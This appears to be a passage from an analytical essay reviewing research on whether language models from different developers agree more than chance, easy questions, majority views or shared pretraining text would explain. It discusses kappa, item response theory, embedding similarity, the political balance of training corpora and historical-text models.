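κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if two respondents answered independently but kept their own habits, such as choosing "agree" most of the time. It is calculated by multiplying the two respondents' shares for each possible answer and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for identical answers, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

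Gürdal and Torul compared raw percentages and also published how often models and economists chose each rating. The table uses those pooled shares for a rough estimate that is not in their paper. The estimate assumes that every model chooses each rating as often as the average model does, and every economist as often as the average economist, so each product is a share squared. The economists' shares exclude the 17.9 percent of cases in which they gave no opinion.

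| Rating | Models | Squared | Economists | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.1% | 0.000 | 16.0% | 0.025 |
| Agree | 59.9% | 0.359 | 40.6% | 0.165 |
| Uncertain | 12.5% | 0.016 | 25.6% | 0.065 |
| Disagree | 24.8% | 0.062 | 14.1% | 0.020 |
| Strongly disagree | 2.7% | 0.001 | 3.8% | 0.001 |
| Expected agreement (from unrounded shares) | | 0.437 | | 0.277 |

Chance alone would therefore make two models match on about 44 percent of statements and two economists on about 28 percent. The corrected figures are

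- models: (0.694 − 0.437) ÷ (1 − 0.437) ≈ 0.46
- economists: (0.391 − 0.277) ÷ (1 − 0.277) ≈ 0.16

Much of the models' raw agreement with each other comes from how often they choose "agree". But correcting for chance reduces the economists' agreement by an even larger proportion. The models agree with each other 1.8 times as often as the economists do, and their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is nearly three times the economists'.

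The pooled shares don't account for differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 favored different ratings, so by chance they would match on only 31 percent of statements, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using each model's own shares would lower the expected agreement a little and raise the models' kappa, and the same applies to the economists. The estimate also treats all statements alike, although nearly everyone agrees with some and almost nobody agrees with others.

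Correlations between ratings support the same conclusion. Gürdal and Torul report an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs of models and 0.37 between pairs of economists. These correlations measure whether two respondents give higher ratings to the same statements. Shifting all of one respondent's answers one step towards "agree" would not change them, so the result does not depend on how often models agree with statements in general.

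### Majority views and individual opinions

Suppose economists split 60 to 40 on a statement, and every model gives the majority answer. Any two models then agree, while two economists picked at random agree only if both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time.

Kappa doesn't remove this difference. If the majority says "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, chance agreement is 50 percent for both groups, so kappa is 1 for the models and 0.04 for the economists. Yet the models in this example have no economic outlook of their own, since they only report what most economists think.

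Comparing models with individual people may therefore mean comparing averages with individuals, and averages always vary less. It would be fairer to compare models with the majority votes of panels. If two panels of 25 economists, drawn at random from the same divided profession, vote on the statement, their majorities match about 74 percent of the time. With panels of 101, they match about 96 percent of the time. Two large panels therefore agree almost as reliably as the imaginary models, even though their members are just as divided as the profession.

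This argument changes the explanation for the agreement more than its practical effect. Someone who asks three assistants about the statement still gets the majority view three times and may never learn that 40 percent of economists reject it. If the models share an economic outlook, they would need different training to disagree, but if they are reporting the majority view, asking them to describe the whole range of opinion may be enough.

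Research on simulated surveys suggests that models can estimate how people's opinions divide when asked to. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the percentages a model gives when asked how people would respond are closer to the spread of human opinion than the probabilities with which it picks each answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures the same difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical. On World Values Survey questions, the divergence from the human answers was 0.23 to 0.38 when the prompt asked for a single answer and, among models that gave usable output, about 0.04 to 0.05 when it asked for a distribution. So a model can estimate fairly well how opinion divides and still give a single answer that doesn't show the division.

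The expert panel provides a partial test of whether models agree because they report the majority view. On average, the 15 models chose the economists' most common rating on 57.8 percent of statements. Two models can't both choose it more often than either does alone, so the average pair both chose it on at most 57.8 percent of statements. But the average pair gave the same rating on 69.4 percent, so on at least 11.6 percent of statements they agreed on a rating other than the economists' most common one.

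Repeating the panel's most common rating can thus account for at most five sixths of the matches between models. Some of the remainder arises because models almost never choose "strongly agree". Where that was the panel's most common rating, models that all chose "agree" matched each other but not the panel, which adds to the 11.6 percent. The models may also be reporting the majority view of another group, such as textbook authors or journalists, that differs from the panel's.

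A more direct test would compare models with individual economists. In the 60–40 example, a model that reports the majority view matches a randomly chosen economist 60 percent of the time, while two randomly chosen economists match each other 52 percent of the time. If models agree with one another but match individual economists no more often than economists match each other, their common answer must come from something other than the majority view among economists.

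### Question difficulty

Respondents also agree when a question is easy. Jo and colleagues studied this problem using tests with right and wrong answers, where it is easier to see. A null model, as they use the term, predicts how often models would agree if only the factors the analyst chose to allow for connected them. Agreement above that prediction is possible evidence of what they call monoculture.

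A simple null model allows only for accuracy. If two models answer shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the questions correctly, it predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of them. For two models with 80 percent accuracy, that is 68 percent. Now suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each has an independent 60 percent chance. Their accuracy is still 80 percent, but they match on all of the easy half and on 52 percent of the hard half, or 76 percent overall. The simple null model would count the extra 8 points as evidence of a connection between them, although there is none.

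To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for designing and scoring tests. In its one-dimensional form, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

Pr(*Yᵢⱼ* = 1) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

where

- *Yᵢⱼ* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong;
- *θⱼ* is the model's ability;
- *dᵢ* sets the question's difficulty, with higher values for easier questions;
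- *aᵢ* is the question's discrimination, or how strongly success depends on ability;
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes 84 percent).

A computer estimates these quantities from the table of right and wrong answers. The analyst then subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result to get a residual. If two models' residuals rise and fall together, the models succeed and fail on the same questions more often than expected from their ability and the questions' difficulty. Jo and colleagues measure excess agreement by the correlation between these residuals.

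Jo and colleagues applied item response theory to two large collections of test results. One, from the HELM benchmark, covers 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The other, from Hugging Face, covers 451 mostly open models and 11,994 harder questions. Two earlier measures that allow only for accuracy had shown strong excess correlations in both collections. Item response theory also showed strong excess correlations when Jo and colleagues set every question to the same difficulty. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

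The same method can also hide a real similarity, because it uses the models themselves to estimate which questions are hard. Its results therefore don't show that the models were never unusually alike. When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models were little more than noise, although models from one company probably have a lot in common. As they added models from other developers, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared.

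They repeated the exercise with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. When the researchers analyzed only the random forests, the forests seemed unrelated. Their common errors became visible after the researchers added programs of other types. A question that every random forest gets wrong looks like a hard question until another type of program gets it right, so excess agreement is hardest to detect in the groups that have the most of it.

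For HELM, Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to work. The Hugging Face results were clearer. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to follow who had built the models and which model family they came from, and did not correspond to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face collection contains some monoculture.

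They also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any agreement. Suppose *m* models have taken a test, and the null model assigns each question a hidden type that determines each model's chance of answering correctly. The proof uses one type for every possible combination of right and wrong answers, up to 2*ᵐ* of them. Knowing a question's type then tells us exactly which models got it right, so one model's answer adds no information about another's, and the models are independent by definition, however similar they are.

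Such a null model explains nothing, since it only restates the data. But less extreme versions have the same tendency. As Jo and colleagues raised the number of abilities in steps from 1 to 64, the excess correlations in both collections fell towards zero. They advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the null model should be allowed to explain away, trying several defensible versions, and looking for the reason if the results differ.

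### Statements with no correct answer

Contested questions usually have no answer key, but the formula still works if *Yᵢⱼ* is 1 when a respondent agrees with a statement. The ability term then represents the respondent's political position, and the difficulty term represents the statement's general appeal, which makes people of all positions more likely to agree with it. Political scientists use such models to place legislators on a left-right scale from their votes.

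When models are the only respondents, though, a statement's general appeal is estimated from their own answers, so any agreement among them is counted as general appeal. Suppose 12 of 15 models agree with a statement. A null model that gives each of them an 80 percent chance of agreeing predicts that 68 percent of pairs will match. Of the 105 actual pairs, 69 match, or 66 percent, so there is no excess. If all 15 gave the same answer to every question, the null model would predict that 100 percent of pairs match, and the test would still find no excess.

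Measuring a statement's appeal by how people answer it avoids this problem. The table does this for the carbon tax and the windfall tax, using the economists' survey answers. Everyone who did not agree with the carbon-tax statement is counted as disagreeing.

| | Carbon tax | Windfall tax |
|---|---|---|
| Split among economists | 93–7 | 54–46 |
| Two individuals match | 87% | 50% |
| Majorities of two 25-person panels match | over 99% | 55% |
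| Ten individuals all give the same answer | 48% | 0.3% |

If ten models all favored the carbon tax, that would not be unusual, because ten economists picked at random would all favor it about half the time. Ten economists would all agree on the windfall tax only about once in 400 tries, so ten models that gave the same answer would be very unlike them. The models would also be unlike ten panels of 25 economists, because any two panels would give the same answer only slightly more than half the time.

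But as Jo and colleagues point out, an analyst who uses a human baseline has to choose a particular population and decide how much human diversity is normal. If the reference group were the general public, the figures for the carbon tax would be very different, because most of the public did not agree with the statement.

Gürdal and Torul use a rough version of this method when they divide the statements into thirds, because they identify the easy ones by how little the economists disagreed. With the same chance levels as before, the match rates on the most disputed third (61 percent for models and 31 percent for economists) give kappas of about 0.31 and 0.05. These values are less reliable than the overall ones because both groups probably used the scale differently on disputed statements. Still, the gap between models and economists is too large for easy statements to explain.

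However, the comparison by thirds can't rule out that models are repeating the majority answer. A statement that splits economists 60 to 40 between "agree" and "disagree" counts as highly disputed, but every model could still answer "agree" because most economists do.

### Similar text

All these methods work only for answers that fall into categories. For free text, researchers often compute the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, which is near 0 when the texts have little in common and 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

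The best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Over half of these were for creative writing, such as a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. The study tested more than 70 models on 100 of the requests, and each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.

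A single model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored 0.1 to 0.2.

But random pairs of answers mostly respond to different requests, so they are a very weak baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whatever ideas they contain. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity between pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and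 "time is a thief". The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas.

Between 20 and 32 percent of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. In that study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models' answers therefore pass 0.8 two to three times as often as different ideas would, so models do repeat ideas, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The revised version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

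Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, and 90 percent of the original study's answers compared it to a river. This is strong convergence on an idea, measured without embeddings. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Models that all repeat the most common human metaphor for time would produce the same result.

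Neither study has a human baseline, so nobody knows how often people would choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Opposite conclusions in similar words

A more basic problem with using embeddings for contested questions is that they mainly reflect a text's topic and only weakly reflect its position. In *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022), the sentences "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" had a similarity of 0.9. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

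Embedding models also have trouble telling which side a longer argument takes. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used embedding models to search for arguments that supported or attacked a claim. With the best of the three models, 39.7 percent of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Deleting words such as "supporting" from the search request hardly changed the similarity scores.

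Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut that error to 2 percent on similar material. But the trained model returned more arguments about the wrong topic. On one test set, the share of results that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. Sparacino and colleagues reduced this side effect in their more capable models by training them on more varied examples.

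Two assistants' answers to the central bank question could score above 0.8 for text similarity even if one recommends accepting higher unemployment and the other opposes it, because both answers would mention interest rates, wages, expectations and the risk of recession. A study that used only text similarity would record this as strong agreement.

On the newest expert-panel statements, models' written reasons diverged much more than their ratings did. One assistant might support a carbon tax because it lets firms find the cheapest ways to cut emissions, and another because the revenue can replace worse taxes. Both would still give a user the same recommendation.

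Variety in the text can overstate variety in the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings of the answers spread, by one measure, over 120 independent directions, up from 44. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the change was not statistically significant. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in style, though the count of ideas is less certain because a larger share of the answers had become too unusual to classify.

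Amayuelas and colleagues partly avoided the problem with stance by comparing each neutral text with the same model's arguments for and against a position. A simpler solution is to restrict the answers so that no one has to measure similarity. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that each asked for a single word, such as the name of a tree, and repeated each prompt eight times per model. Two answers match only if they are the same word, apart from plurals and spelling variants.

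"Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent of those for tools. When the prompt asked for any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, and they largely omitted some answers that people often give second, such as "orange" for a fruit. The majority-report pattern also appears here, on questions where nothing is at stake.

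"Oak" was just as dominant when models could answer at any length, so the one-word format did not create the effect. But models agreed much less in categories with no obvious example. The most common virtue, "honesty", made up only 23 percent of the answers. These results, which don't depend on embeddings, establish that models from many developers share default choices, but not how far the models would agree on a windfall tax, where choosing one answer means rejecting another.

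### A test that would settle the question

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used a design close to the one that contested questions need. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, a task with no correct answer. They compared the rankings with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes. Earlier studies mostly used recruits who all received the same instructions, which can make people's answers more alike.

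The two researchers then calculated how much overlap to expect from the position and length of the chosen sentences alone. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 overlapped on 62 percent of their choices, but 42 points of that came from both models' preference for sentences of certain positions and lengths. To check the calculation, the researchers paired other selection methods with a random one, which should produce no more than the expected overlap. The difference between actual and expected overlap was always within 0.006 of zero.

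| Pair | Excess overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 0.093 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

Comparing a model with itself shows how much agreement is possible when answers vary from run to run. By that standard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are very close, but not typical. The median pair of models had about 2.3 times as much excess agreement as readers did, and the smallest models agreed no more than readers. The gap between models and readers also depends on how their answers were selected. Models gave their top choices, while the researchers drew at random from everything a reader had marked. Treating the models' choices the same way roughly halved the gap for the two leading models.

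Models could still agree partly because they report the majority view. No model matched readers detectably better than readers matched one another, but this is weak evidence against that explanation, because the readers had so little in common that even perfect knowledge of their majority choices would have helped only slightly. On a typical document, that knowledge would have raised the excess overlap with a reader from 0.6 sentences to 0.8, and the best model reached 0.7. A test on contested questions needs people whose majority view is easier to distinguish from an individual's.

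To test whether models agree more than chance and easy questions would produce, researchers would use new policy statements that no one had answered in public, so that neither people nor models could repeat a published result. Economists, members of the public and models would answer them in the same few weeks. Each respondent would see every statement at least twice, once in reversed form, to measure self-agreement and detect any tendency to say yes regardless of the statement. The models would come from as many developers as possible, including unconventional ones, because similarity within a narrow group can be hard to detect without different models for comparison. Researchers would also choose their null models, the baselines for expected agreement, before seeing the answers.

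The most informative statements would be those on which economists split almost evenly. On these, the majority depends largely on who took part, so two panels of 25 economists would have the same majority only slightly more than half the time. If models from different developers agreed no more often than such panels, a tendency to report the majority view would be enough to explain their agreement on other statements. Agreement on nearly all of the evenly split statements would mean that the models share something that the economists do not.

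The main obstacle is finding people to answer the questions. The expert panel took 14 years to produce the 885 statements that Gürdal and Torul used, and few of those divided economists evenly. Members of the public are easier to recruit, but researchers would have to make sure that participants didn't use a chatbot to answer.

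## Whether similar pretraining text explains the agreement

If the agreement left after these corrections is real, the most obvious explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. Models may agree because they have learned from the same documents, in which case a developer could get a model with different opinions by collecting text independently. But the particular documents may hardly matter, because any large collection of web pages, news and books contains about the same mix of arguments. Independent collection would then produce the same opinions again.

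### Which documents models share

Some developers publish the text they train on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the named datasets behind several of these open models. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shares seven datasets with SmolLM3, seven with Marin 8B, and two large ones with the Swiss model Apertus.

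Such counts probably understate the overlap, because datasets with different names can contain the same pages. Many of these datasets are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two teams that filter it for readable English will keep many of the same pages.

The companies behind the best-known assistants don't disclose what is in their training data, so researchers have to infer it from what the models can reproduce. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 20-word phrases typical of news that the Chinese government had scripted or curated. They gave models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models could supply the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. In a later update, co-author Messing found substantially higher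 rates for newer models.

Rival companies have therefore almost certainly trained on some of the same sentences, though not necessarily on the same pages. Waight and colleagues also searched an open collection of Chinese web text for passages that matched the state's material. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The test does not measure how much of the companies' training text overlaps, and it does not cover English writing on economics.

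### The political balance of training text

Ceron and colleagues looked for political content in the training text of three open model families whose datasets overlap as little as possible: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They sampled documents uniformly at random, taking 500,000 from OLMo's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the others. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded documents that weren't in English.

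Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, then labeled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted.

| Text | Use | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
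| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row, but more than 93 percent of the documents are neutral, so even a low classifier error rate could distort the ratios. If the classifier mislabeled 1 percent of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of Dolma 3's left-leaning total.

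The researchers' checks only partly show how accurately the two models label political slant. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, the models correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that they undercount left-leaning text. The check on training documents included no neutral ones, so it can't show how often the models label a neutral web page as slanted. The models' instructions also gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language and "death tax" as right-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

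Another check used the documents' sources. Of the documents from 94 popular American news outlets, 80 to 86 percent came from outlets whose articles leaned left more often than right. However, 74 of the 94 outlets were in that group, so an equal number of documents from each outlet would have given 79 percent. The news text probably does lean left, but this mostly reflects which outlets exist and attract readers. There is little sign that the people who built the corpora favored one side.

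### Positions on eight issues

A general lean says little about economic policy, so Ceron and colleagues also measured positions on eight issues, three of them economic. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and each corpus received the score

*S* = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

which runs from −1 to +1. The scores below follow from the published counts for two of the corpora.

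| Issue | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, lower debt) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
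| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

In both corpora, about three quarters of the documents that took a position on free markets and deregulation opposed them. If models repeat the majority view, an imbalance this large would be enough to make them all give the same answer.

The two columns are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Across all pairs of the four pretraining corpora, the average correlation is 0.96. This is good evidence that separately built collections of English text contain a similar balance of opinion, as the kind-of-writing explanation requires. But shared documents could also explain the correlations, because the corpora may contain many of the same web pages under different names.

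The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly in degree from OLMo's two pretraining corpora on foreign policy and liberal economic policy, but all four are on the same side.

### Whether models follow their own text

To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They put each statement in six forms, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 sets of instructions and ran every combination 30 times. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, so the overall pattern is unlikely to come from wording or random sampling.

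The correlation between a model's positions on the eight issues and those in its training text averaged 0.88 across seven comparisons, five of which involved versions of OLMo. It was 0.92 for OLMo's base model and its main corpus, 0.88 for Falcon and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. These figures are imprecise because each correlation is based on only eight issues. The 95 percent confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, includes zero.

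A larger problem is that the corpora are too alike to show whether a model follows its own. If a model's correlation with corpus A is *r*, and the correlation between corpora A and B is *q*, its correlation with corpus B must lie within

*rq* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *q*²))

Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb, its training corpus, is 0.88 (*r*), and RefinedWeb's correlation with The Pile is 0.997 (*q*). Falcon's correlation with The Pile must therefore be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Pairing a model with a corpus it did not train on, as The Pile is for Falcon, would give nearly the same result.

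Much of the correlation also comes from how the researchers phrased the issues. The left-leaning position is to support four of them, such as welfare, and oppose the other four, such as budget cuts. Based on the published counts, a model that took the left-leaning side of all eight with equal strength, whatever its training text emphasized, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with The Pile. These are higher than the actual figures for Falcon and Pythia, so for these two models the correlation shows little more than that the model and its training text both lean left.

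Using language models to label documents adds a risk of circularity. If language models share a slant, it could affect their labels and make the corpora look more like the models than they are. Human labels for 200 documents reduce this risk but don't remove it. The two people who labeled them agreed least on restrictive financial policy, one of the economic issues.

Ceron and colleagues say that the link is an association and that changing the pretraining text might not change a model's positions in proportion. Their result makes the pretraining explanation plausible, since corpora that leaned in different political directions, or to the right, would have been evidence against it.

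### When the positions appear in training

OLMo's developers published the model at several stages of training, along with the text used at each stage. The base model already took the same side as the finished assistant on the issues, though often weakly. Its correlation with the text from the final part of pretraining was 0.91. After training on example answers, the model's correlation with those answers was 0.96, and after preference training, its correlation with the text from that stage was 0.93. Ceron and colleagues infer that the model already matches its training text by the end of pretraining.

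The base model takes the same sides, which supports this explanation. The small rise in the correlation is not evidence for it, because a correlation ignores how strong the positions are. It would be the same if post-training had doubled the strength of every position. OLMo's positions did differ in strength between stages. The post-training text was also more one-sided than the pretraining text, with significantly stronger positions on five of the eight issues in the example answers and on three in the preference pairs.

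For OLMo, pretraining seems to determine which side the model favors, while post-training may affect how strongly it favors that side. Even a weak tendency can produce full agreement at temperature 0. Neither Falcon nor Pythia has a comparable set of stages, so nobody knows whether OLMo is typical.

### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can test directly whether pretraining text is a cause by changing the text and measuring the effect. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave existing models further pretraining on partisan text. Ceron and colleagues count it among several studies that slightly shifted a model's political leaning.

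Waight and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of web pages. They then gave each version the same kind of English-language post-training. They compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China's leaders and institutions with those of a version trained without the extra text.

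All three kinds of text made the answers in Chinese more favorable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra text and the one trained on random web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

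The comparison is persuasive because both kinds of news covered the same events in the same language, so the wording and slant of the scripted articles must account for much of the difference. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it, which is also consistent with the text being the source of the influence.

It is less clear how far the result extends to economics in English. Llama 2's pretraining data had little Chinese text to outweigh the new articles, whereas any large English corpus already contains many arguments about taxes and interest rates. The new articles also came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues say they can't tell how closely this resembles how companies train their models.

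They did find the expected pattern in commercial models. For each question about China, they compared a model's answer to a Chinese prompt with its answer to the same prompt in English. Another language model judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. Human readers who compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which made the same choice about 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the readers were no more likely to choose one answer than the other.

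Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants are friendlier to the Chinese government in Chinese. Text that both companies collected from the Chinese-language web explains this better than post-training does, since neither company has an obvious reason to train its assistant that way and it would be a strange coincidence if both had. This is the strongest evidence that pretraining text can make rival models lean the same way. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, both companies' models also tended to describe governments more favorably in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation.

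The same mechanism can make one model's answers differ between languages, which fits the finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that answers from different developers' models shift in similar ways when the prompt language changes.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

A more drastic experiment replaces the entire corpus. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, so the main difference between the two models is their training text.

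One question to ask both is whether a country should be on the gold standard, where a government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. This limits how far the central bank can respond to unemployment. Hardly any economists favor the gold standard today, but it was orthodox policy in December 1930, when talkie's text ends. Britain abandoned it nine months later.

If talkie's answers defended the gold standard and its twin's rejected it, the difference in training text would be the natural explanation. If both rejected it, either later text had leaked into talkie's corpus or something other than the text was producing the answer. But the first result wouldn't show whether opinions or evidence in the text made the difference. Writers in 1930 had different opinions from modern ones, and they also had less evidence, since most of the Great Depression hadn't happened yet.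 A question about values, such as how much unemployment is as bad as a given rise in prices, would separate the two better.

No one seems to have published such a test. Levine and colleagues compare the twins on language, arithmetic and general knowledge but not on opinions. The closest experiment is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), where talkie and GPT-5.5 completed the same 12 sentences. The sentences were adapted from old opinion polls and all concern morals. In one, based on a question from 1936, the model judges a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can support the household.

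The study examined people's beliefs about the past. Each of 240 participants tried to predict one model's answers, talked with it, and then rated how much people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who had talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who had GPT-5.5. Participants evidently found talkie's answers different, but the study didn't measure how often the two models disagreed. GPT-5.5 is also far more capable and had different post-training, so differences between the models could have causes other than their pretraining text.

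The twin would be a better comparison, but the project's download page, talkie-lm, lists it only as a base model. Another problem is that modern models helped train the chat version of talkie. The developers started with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and later trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes its behavior less true to the period. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists.

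If the chat version gave a balanced survey of the arguments about the gold standard, it might have learned to do this from Claude. A safer test would be to give both base models the beginning of a sentence about the gold standard and compare how they continue it.

Even the base models differ in more than the date of their training text. The old documents contain many scanning errors. In the developers' tests, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Talkie also learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal from later text that got through the filters. This leak is especially relevant to this question because Roosevelt took the United States off gold in 1933.

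A second historical model avoids some of these problems. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text published between 1700 and 1913. The example answers used in post-training could contain only words from a historical source passage and common function words such as "the". Modern models were still involved, since Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a language model chose which examples to keep.

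With TypewriterLM, researchers could also study agreement, which a single pair of twins can't show. If TypewriterLM and talkie usually gave the same answers to economic questions, and those answers differed from modern models' answers, the period of the text would be a likely cause. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, is concerned with historical research and cautions that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. That matters less here, because the question is how the text affects a model.

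### Text that models find by searching

Assistants also read new text when they search the web to answer a question. Search results could make models agree even if their training text had nothing in common. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) proposes this explanation for a case of agreement in Japan's general election of February 2026.

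In the week before a Japanese election, researchers asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of 11 parties an invented voter should choose. Most of the 36,300 requests included the voter's opinion on one issue. Left-leaning opinions led all five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party much more often. When the voter opposed changing the constitution, the chance of that recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Yet two other left-wing parties, the Social Democratic Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, also opposed changing it.

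Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the sources that models can access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese newspapers block AI companies' software. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several models. Political parties' websites, mostly the Communist Party's, were the main type of source in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers.
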